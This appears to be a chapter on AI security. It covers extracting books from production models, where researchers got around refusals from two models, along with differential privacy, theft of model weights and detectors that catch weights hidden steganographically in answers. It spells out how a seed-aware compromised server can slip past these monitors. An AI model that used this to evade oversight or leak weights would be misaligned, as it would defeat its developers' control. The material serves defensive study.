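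Commercial services add safeguards against extracting training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of these safeguards from August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. These are the results for *Harry Potter*, with the cost of the continuation stage.

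| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their safety. Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A passage counted as recovered only if it had at least 100 matching words in the right order, with only small gaps. As a check, the team tried the attack on a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and it failed at the first step.

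### How long a match must be

A short match may only show that a phrase is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries written later. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for ten tokens. The test's false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the model correctly continued 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

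The length of matches is also central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This measure counts every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt.

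In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also co-wrote the other studies of books described here, considers the measure invalid. Five words are too few, and a capable model could assemble a match from the names and events in the summaries. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even when fine-tuned on machine-written stories, which Liu and colleagues use as a comparison.

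The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the matches down by length. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the average score was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the matched words appeared only in matches of five to nine words. Matches of 50 words or more contained 5.6% of the matched words, or roughly 2.7% of an average book. However, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in matches of that length. Fine-tuning therefore seems to expose extensive memorisation of a few books, but the score greatly overstates memorisation for most.

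This is a poor way to pirate books, because writing the summaries requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 each.

A model can also hold text that nobody could realistically extract. If each attempt produces a passage with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. A 2026 study by Cooper and Swanberg's team found that such low probabilities can still be evidence of memorisation, because comparable text that is new to the model has even lower ones. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts.

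### Membership inference

Membership inference can do harm even when the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that person's diagnosis. Attackers typically look for an unusually low loss on the record, which is easier to recognise when they can compare it with the loss of a model that never trained on that record.

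Lower loss on a text is, on average, only a weak clue that the model was trained on it. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, which many people took as a sign that such models leak little. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can memorise individual examples completely even when the average difference is small.

An attack that infers whether a record was in the training set is better judged by its recall at a very low false-positive rate than by its accuracy, which can be close to chance even when the attack identifies some people with certainty. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 patients whose records were in the training set and 1,000 whose records were not. Ten of the first group have such unusual records that the attack identifies them with certainty, and it guesses at random for everyone else. On average, it classifies 505 members and 500 non-members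 correctly, an accuracy of 50.25%. An attacker who acts only on the certain identifications would still expose ten people without any false positives.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any single record. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

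The number ε bounds how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If S is the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the training set", the formula becomes

recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a recall of at most about 0.74%. The bound applies to every record, including the ten unusual patients.

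In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model at Google with a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined result. The team tested about a million training samples and found no memorisation, not even near-copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

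The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat counts as a separate sequence. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data. For a sequence that appears seven times, the standard bound raises ε to 14 and e^ε to 1.2 million, too high to give useful protection. The memorisation test suggests that the model leaks less in practice than this worst case allows.

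The cost in accuracy is large, as scores on three standard tests show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (no privacy guarantee) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, made a closer comparison by fine-tuning one model on the same Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy. When the resulting models wrote about recent AI topics, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of claims without differential privacy and 31.6% with it (ε = 8). The model before fine-tuning scored 32.9%, so private training had taught it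 essentially nothing new about these topics. They also found that a fact must recur several times before a privately trained model learns it, so differential privacy keeps out public facts that appear only once as well as private details such as a patient's diagnosis.

### Checking card numbers

A simpler defence is to remove secrets before training, or to block them in the model's output. Payment-card numbers are easier to detect because their last digit is a check digit. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits, including those it didn't double. The total must be a multiple of 10.

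Payment companies publish the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing software. Its eight undoubled 1s add up to 8, its seven doubled 1s add up to 14, and its doubled 4 is 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 31, and the number fails. For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit works, so a random string passes one time in ten.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 real card numbers and 100,000 other 16-digit strings, such as order and tracking numbers. A filter that flags every 16-digit string has a precision of about 1%. Also requiring a valid check digit keeps all the real cards and only about 10,000 of the other strings, which raises precision to 9%. Card numbers also start with digits assigned to their issuers. If checking those digits removed four fifths of the remaining false alarms, precision would reach 33%.

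The filter would still raise some false alarms. The published test number passes the check although it belongs to nobody, and so does every valid mobile phone serial number, because those numbers use the same check. These errors do little harm in training data, because a developer can replace the digits with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page. When applied to a model's output, however, the filter could remove an order number that a customer needs. It also misses card numbers written in words or split between two lines, unless someone has written rules for those cases.

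A sentence such as "the tenant above the bakery on Mill Lane has stopped taking her lithium" has no check digit for a filter to test. The same words could come from a leaked medical file, a novel or an interview that the tenant gave willingly. A rule that flagged every statement about someone's health would remove a great deal of journalism and fiction. Even with contact details, privacy can depend on where they appear. The person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them online for a software project, but had not offered them for use elsewhere.

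Differential privacy can protect the sentence about the tenant even if nobody recognises it as private, as long as it appears in very few training sequences. It offers much less protection for a secret that recurs across thousands of a company's emails, such as the name of an unreleased product. A format filter would miss that name unless someone had added it to a list.

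## Stealing model weights and tampering from inside

Distillers have to work from a model's answers, but someone who breaks into the developer's computers can copy the weights file and run the whole model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such models. People with inside access can also alter a model or its answers, or steal the methods behind it.

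### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It also defined five security levels, each with the protection needed against one class and all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Logging in takes more than a password |
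| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stay on an isolated network, except when serving customers |

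The study lists 38 attack methods in nine families. Four are mostly conventional break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation; eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and recruiting or coercing people. Strong protection against one family does not make up for weak protection against another, so encrypted storage, for example, does little against a bribed employee who has the key.

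RAND therefore recommends two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attempts, two layers would let through 1% and four would let through 0.01%. These figures don't hold if one administrator can switch off several layers at once, so who controls the layers matters more than how many there are.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

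### Where developers stand

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter internal security standard, with more than 100 controls to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people approve access. The company says the controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states, which would place the standard near RAND's level 3. However, level 3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. This is Anthropic's description of its own security, and the company does not claim protection against the state-backed groups at level 4.

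At least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly before RAND's study appeared. The study cites the leaks of language models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Public reports are probably a poor guide to how often attackers succeed, because many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

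### Suppliers and insiders

A developer's security also depends on its suppliers. Developers often buy training data from other companies, which may keep copies. They also build on software that outsiders maintain, and a package they install may run with much of the access their own programs have. RAND's precedents include the December 2022 compromise of a package used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and a backdoor in the compression tool xz that a programmer reported in March 2024. At level 3, RAND expects a developer to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioning.

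An outsider can also acquire an insider's access. A breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, where media software lacked a security update that had been available for more than two years. RAND puts rogue employees and criminal gangs in the same class because robust defences against them require similar investment, and some measures work against both. Reducing the number of people with access, for example, leaves fewer to bribe or impersonate. Some experts wanted to cut this number to the low tens, but others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

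An insider can also do damage by changing the weights or the software that runs them. RAND's study is about theft, but one of its level 3 measures, frequently comparing systems with a trusted copy of their configuration, also helps here. A developer could similarly check the weights against a cryptographic hash recorded at release. This check can't detect interference with training that happened before the hash was recorded. Detecting that would take something like the tamper-proof training record that Forethought proposed against data poisoning.

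### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Developers also have to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor who stole two years of advances could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing.

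A description of one such technique might take a thousand words, or about 6,000 bytes, while a one-terabyte weights file is more than 160 million times as large. An employee could email the description, photograph it on a screen or memorize it, and no practical limit on network traffic would prevent this. The developer also can't keep information about the technique on a few guarded servers, because researchers need it in their code, documents and discussions.

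Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought methods relying on people, including careless conversation, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only part of the information.

The study sets out five levels of protection for insights, matching its five levels for weights. The first two resemble ordinary good practice, and the study suggests that most leading developers may already follow them. Level 3 adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept restrictions on travel. These measures are likely to slow research more than guarding a weights file does, because they limit what colleagues can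 tell each other. A company might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### A cap on outgoing traffic

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, whereas a 500-word answer takes up about 3,000 bytes. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, stealing one terabyte takes

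10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

The same cap allows about 333 answers per second, or 29 million a day. An alarm can go off well before traffic reaches the cap if the traffic exceeds what customers' answers should require.

Capping outgoing data is about the simplest use of domain knowledge in AI security, because the rule follows from the sizes of weights and answers alone. It works however the thief got in, if the thief can't change the cap and has to send the weights over the network rather than carry them out on a disk.

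Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary controls of this kind in 2025. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

Capping outgoing data is difficult for large services because they send out so much text. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about one terabyte a day and that a leading model takes up about the same. A cap high enough for all this text would also let a thief take the weights in a day. A reader estimated in reply that the model takes up 1 to 10 terabytes and that each data centre sends out the same range daily, so the theft could take from a few hours to ten days.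 But a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and staff would soon notice. Using a tenth of it would take ten times as long.

RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives a 25% chance that they could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses by an author who disclaims expertise in security. The post also notes that an attacker who controls the servers could run the model there without taking the weights.

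### Compression on both sides

A developer can lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave. In arithmetic coding, identical copies of a small language model on each side of the boundary predict the next token. A token that the small model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send, so a token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits.

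Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Automatically choosing a version of the small model adapted to the subject reduced this to 10%. At 10%, a terabyte of daily text fits under a cap of about 1.2 megabytes per second, and stealing a one-terabyte model under that cap takes ten days instead of one.

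The team also tried a much more extreme method, in which the strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply. Depending on the test, the method corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that the weaker model had got wrong but a stronger one could solve. In several tests, though, the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Customers would often get a worse reply, so the method is not yet a practical way to protect a commercial service.

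Thieves can compress the weights too. They can accept a slow and imperfect method, because they need to unpack the file only once and can repair some of the damage with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces groups of weights with references to a small set of typical patterns. It made a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 14 times smaller, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After further training, the compressed model scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

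A model with 7 billion parameters lost much more. At 1.52 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but the team measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked. A 14-fold reduction has better support, and it would cut the ten days above to about 17 hours, which more than cancels what the developer gained by compressing text.

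Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the thief hid the weights in answers sent to fake customers:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake customers and s = 10%. Its assumptions give these times.

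| What each customer receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression. A developer could therefore gain a lot by keeping the weights on servers that send out only text, and using separate machines to turn that text into speech or video. The last column is probably too favourable to the thief, because even a 28-fold reduction lowered the smaller model's score to 48.4%. The assumption of 200,000 fake customers is also generous.

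The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day. A thief sending only text would then have about a 0.25% chance of taking the uncompressed weights unnoticed, but an 83% chance of taking the compressed ones. In reality, the daily chance of detection should depend on how much the thief sends, which the formula leaves out.

Training a model to resist compression made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made looks more useful, although it can only help trace a theft afterwards. The watermark survived further training, but deliberate removal was not tested.

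### Re-running the answers

Hiding weights in ordinary text is a form of steganography, which means concealing one message inside another. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a compromised server can choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The answer still reads naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text will miss it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking how the server chose the words in its answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The prompt, weights and seed together should therefore determine the answer. The developer records the prompts, seeds and answers, and a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample. If it gets a different token, the original server may have tampered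 with the answer.

Honest servers sometimes disagree too, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. The checking program therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token and flags the improbable ones. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without being flagged. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one day. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference that would matter for a service producing billions of tokens.

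This check can also catch some tampering, such as a server that returns manipulated answers or secretly runs a different model. It would not catch poisoned weights, because the trusted server would run the same weights and get the same answers. It also depends on the attacker being unable to control the trusted server or the logs, or to predict which answers the developer will check. An insider on the security team might be able to do all three.

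In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that the 2025 rule was hard to turn into a usable alarm. The original paper had not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens, so they raised the alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this caused a false alarm in at least 98% of harmless streams. It also missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed.

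Their alternative adds up weak evidence across answers. The developer first measures how often harmless answers contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding. If this rate is q, the program starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. On harmless traffic, the average multiplier is (0.1 × 5.5) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200.

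Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 200. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 1%, allowing for errors in measuring q, however long the monitoring lasts. This holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same, so a developer would have to measure q again if any of these changes.

In tests on four models, the new method raised no false alarms and caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A server that knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can confine the hidden data to tokens that rounding might plausibly have changed. The method caught such an attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another model, it missed such an attack at 0.030 bits per token in every test.

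At that second rate, leaking one terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. Even if the attacker controlled every answer from a service that produced 500 billion tokens a day, the leak would take about 17 months, or between five and six weeks if the attacker first compressed the weights 14-fold. The tests covered only 250 answers at a time, so a leak that long might still be detected. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, which fit in a few dozen answers.

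## Network intrusion detection and the argument for domain knowledge

A cap on outgoing traffic works by comparing a system's behaviour with an explicit statement of how it should behave. Security researchers developed this approach much earlier to find intruders on computers and networks, and its strengths and weaknesses are easiest to see in intrusion detection.

### Profiles, signatures and specifications

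In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems followed. In this model, the system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour and reports any new entry in the computer's logs that departs from it, so it can detect an attack without anyone knowing in advance how the attack works. For example, it raises an alarm if an accountant who always logs in on weekday mornings starts copying files at 3 a.m.

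Because the system keeps updating its profile of normal activity, an intruder can gradually train it to accept illegitimate activity as normal, as Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The main alternative at the time was signature detection, which searches for traces of known attacks. It works well on those attacks but misses new ones, and someone has to keep the list of signatures up to date.

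*Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) described a third approach, which Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt described more fully in 1997. Privileged programs have rights that ordinary users lack, so a flaw in one can give an intruder control of the whole computer. These flaws are often subtle, and analysts cannot write a signature for an attack on an undiscovered flaw. Ko's team instead specified what each program should do, based on its purpose and the computer's security policy, and a monitor reported any action that violated the specification.

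One example is fingerd, a program that told people on other computers who was logged in. Its specification might allow it to listen for requests on one network port, read files that are open to everyone, and start one other program, which looks up the answer. In 1988, the Morris worm sent fingerd a request that was too long for the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote part of the program's working memory and made it start a command shell, through which the worm could run any command. A monitor would have reported the shell because starting one is not on the list of permitted actions, even though the specification doesn't mention long requests or worms.

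Specifications can also prevent a common type of false alarm. A statistical profile would flag a legitimate action that a program performs only once a year, but a specification can allow it.

Ko reported that a prototype detected several known attacks instantly, and that the specifications were short and precise. Known attacks are a weak test of a method meant to catch unknown ones, although a specification doesn't describe attacks, so it has no obvious reason to work only on familiar ones. A more serious limitation is that an intruder may not need to do anything forbidden. Someone who logs in with a stolen password and reads the victim's email uses every program as its author intended.

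### A thousand false alarms

Attacks usually make up a far smaller share of network traffic than fraud did of card payments in the earlier example, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless connections, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%.

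Axelsson made a similar calculation for a small installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that only about 2% of alarms are genuine. For that share to reach 66%, the false-positive rate has to fall to 0.001%. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces the share only to 58%, so the share depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall.

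Axelsson also calculated that if every ten log entries counted as one event, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms a day for a single security officer with other duties. No one had studied how security staff react to false alarms, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to rules written by experts, so domain knowledge only helps if honest users almost never break the rules.

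### Unusual and harmful

By 2010, researchers had published many detectors that learned what normal traffic looked like, but few network operators used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen, such as spam that resembles earlier spam. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic and must recognise attacks it has never seen, which is harder.

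Errors are also unusually harmful in this field. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do great damage, whereas an online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book. Traffic varies so much, even on a quiet network, that "normal" is hard to define. Researchers struggle to test detectors properly because companies rarely share records of their traffic.

Sommer and Paxson also stressed the difference between unusual and harmful traffic. A detector can report that a connection is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. For example, a new backup program that sends 40 gigabytes overnight is unusual but harmless.

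Several of these problems remained in 2023, according to *AI for Security*, Rhode's survey of the field for a British reference guide. Analysts still have to check whether an anomaly is a threat, experts have to label training data, and few good public datasets exist for comparing products. A product may also look better on public data than it is, because other tools may already have identified the attacks in that data.

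But Rhode also gives reasons to prefer learned detectors to rules. Technology and attacks change quickly, so people have to keep rewriting rules, while a learned detector can update itself from new data. In some research on finding software vulnerabilities, learned models also raised fewer false alarms than rules did.

One clear advantage of rules is that their alarms describe what went wrong, for example that fingerd has started a command shell. A high anomaly score gives the analyst only a place to start looking.

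### The argument in three premises

The case for defences based on domain knowledge can be set out as follows:

1. Attackers can make their inputs look statistically ordinary.
2. Many harmful acts must still break a rule of the domain.
3. People can know these rules, and check them, independently of the model under attack.

If all three are true, checking the rules should catch attacks that a learned detector misses.

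The first premise has strong support. For example, poisoned documents written in ordinary prose get through filters, and distillers' prompts can look like any customer's. Whether the third premise is true depends largely on how the defender builds the check. A rule taken from a published standard is independent of the model, unlike a rule learned from the same data as the model.

The second premise is an empirical claim that researchers have to test separately in each setting. In a water-treatment plant, physical laws link the flow into a tank to its level, so an attacker who falsifies one reading may contradict another. Network protocols are much less restrictive. They govern only the form in which computers exchange messages, so an attacker who logs in with a stolen password can still follow them.

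The word "many" in the second premise is also too weak to support a lasting defence. Suppose that four out of five known kinds of attack break a rule. The rule might catch 80% of attacks at first, but attackers who learn about it can switch to the fifth kind. In the long run, the defence works only if no easy and effective attack complies with the rules. It also requires that honest users rarely break the rules, which is not among the premises.

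### Attacks that obey the protocol

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues tested whether attackers can evade detection within the limits that network protocols impose. They trained classifiers to sort records of network connections into harmless traffic and several kinds of attack. Each record in their main dataset, derived from one made in 1999, has 41 features, such as the protocol and service used.

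The attack program had full access to the classifier. At each step, it changed whichever feature would do most to make an attack look harmless, then corrected any values the change had made impossible. For example, if it changed the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which transfers files using the TCP protocol, it would also switch the connection's protocol to TCP and set any features that don't occur with TCP to zero.

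In one run, the test data contained 6,416 attack records. The classifier misclassified 2,532 of them (39%) as harmless before they were altered. The program disguised almost all of the remaining 3,884, changing an average of about four features in each. It often changed the service to IRC, a chat service, because most IRC connections in the training data were harmless. The reported success rates were above 95% across the datasets tested.

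Real attackers can't control every feature. A message's round-trip time, for instance, depends partly on the network. The team therefore locked random sets of features and tried again on 317 attacks that the classifier had recognised with particular confidence. The success rate began to fall noticeably once the program could change only about 12 of the 41 features. When it could change only five, it still succeeded just under half the time.

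However, the program altered connection records without sending any traffic. If the service listed in a record of a web server attack is changed to chat, the record may still obey the protocol but describe a connection that could not have carried out the attack. The experiment therefore shows that many misleading records can obey protocol rules, but it probably overstates how many an attacker could produce with real traffic.

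### Attacks that break learned rules

A second study with the same lead author, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues, 2021), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that up to 82% of the misleading records produced by a standard attack broke the rules of the domain.

The team learned these rules from data. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of connection: remote login over TCP, address lookup over TCP, address lookup over UDP, and clock setting over UDP. The method deletes the candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is clock setting", because address lookup over UDP breaks it. It keeps the rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is address lookup or clock setting", which every record satisfies. This rule excludes remote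 login over UDP.

In the experiments, the team used the most permissive rules the method can produce, to give the attacker the best chance. Each rule lists one value for every feature, and a record satisfies the rule by matching any one of those values. Of about 10,000 possible rules for the network data, the team kept 5,330. The team also learned 1,995 rules for a second dataset of phishing sites and genuine web pages.

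The standard attack, projected gradient descent, adjusts many features at each step and ignores the rules. Afterwards, a solver tried to repair each illegal record by changing up to a fifth of its features. On the phishing data, the solver failed on about 40% of the records, and many of the records that did satisfy the rules no longer fooled the classifier. Enforcing the rules restored 34% of the classifier's accuracy. Part of this gain comes from counting every record that still broke a rule as correctly classified, which is reasonable if the defender rejects such records.

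The team also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two network datasets, compared with images | One network dataset and one phishing dataset |
| Features in the shared network dataset | 41 | 11 |
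| Rules | Which values can occur with each protocol | Combinations of all the features |
| When the attack takes account of the rules | At every change | After the attack has finished |
| Main result | More than 95% of attempts succeeded | Up to 82% of the standard attack's records broke a rule |

These results are compatible. The standard attack produces mostly impossible records because it ignores the rules while it runs. The 2020 program followed its rules from the start, and the one-feature attack of 2021 rarely broke any because it changed so little. Both suggest that protocol rules mainly stop attackers who don't take them into account. The number of features may matter too, since an attacker has fewer things to change when a classifier uses 11 features rather than 41, but neither study isolated this effect.

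The second premise therefore looks weak for evasion on networks. It might hold better for rules about what a particular computer should do, such as the specification for fingerd, because these rules restrict the harmful act as well as the form of the messages.

### The cost of learning the rules

Learned rules can also reject harmless traffic. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to unaltered test records, 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the phishing records broke at least one rule. Some of these records were attacks, so the figures are not false-positive rates. But if 1.7% of harmless connections broke a rule, a network with 1,000,000 connections a day would have about 17,000 false alarms a day. If there were also 100 attacks that day and the rules caught them all, fewer than 1% of alarms would be genuine. The team suggests using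 violations to select traffic for closer inspection, and treating a rise in violations as a sign that normal traffic has changed.

Learning the rules from the classifier's own training data also undermines the third premise. The method deletes a rule as soon as one record breaks it, so an attacker who inserted a single record of remote login over UDP would remove the rule forbidding it. The method assumes that the data contains no such errors. A rule copied from a published standard would survive this poisoning, although real software sometimes departs from the standard.

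Some of the learned rules match what experts know, such as the rule that a rejected connection carries no data. Others describe the particular attacks in the dataset. For example, failed connections to one service were always spread over many destinations, which is typical of intruders scanning a network. This pattern is useful, but a legitimate program could violate it.

### Security principles inside the detector

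Domain knowledge can also go into the detector itself. In *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2020) labelled each type of attack in a 2017 dataset with the security principles it violates (confidentiality, integrity or availability). Flooding a server with requests, for example, violates availability. They then selected the three features that best identified each attack, which left 22 of the original 78, and labelled those features with the same principles.

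When this detector raises an alarm, an analyst can see how much each principle contributed. A high score for availability, for example, suggests a flood of requests. This helps the analyst judge whether unusual traffic is harmful, but it doesn't provide the independent check that the third premise requires, because the detector still learns from examples and contains no rules to check traffic against.

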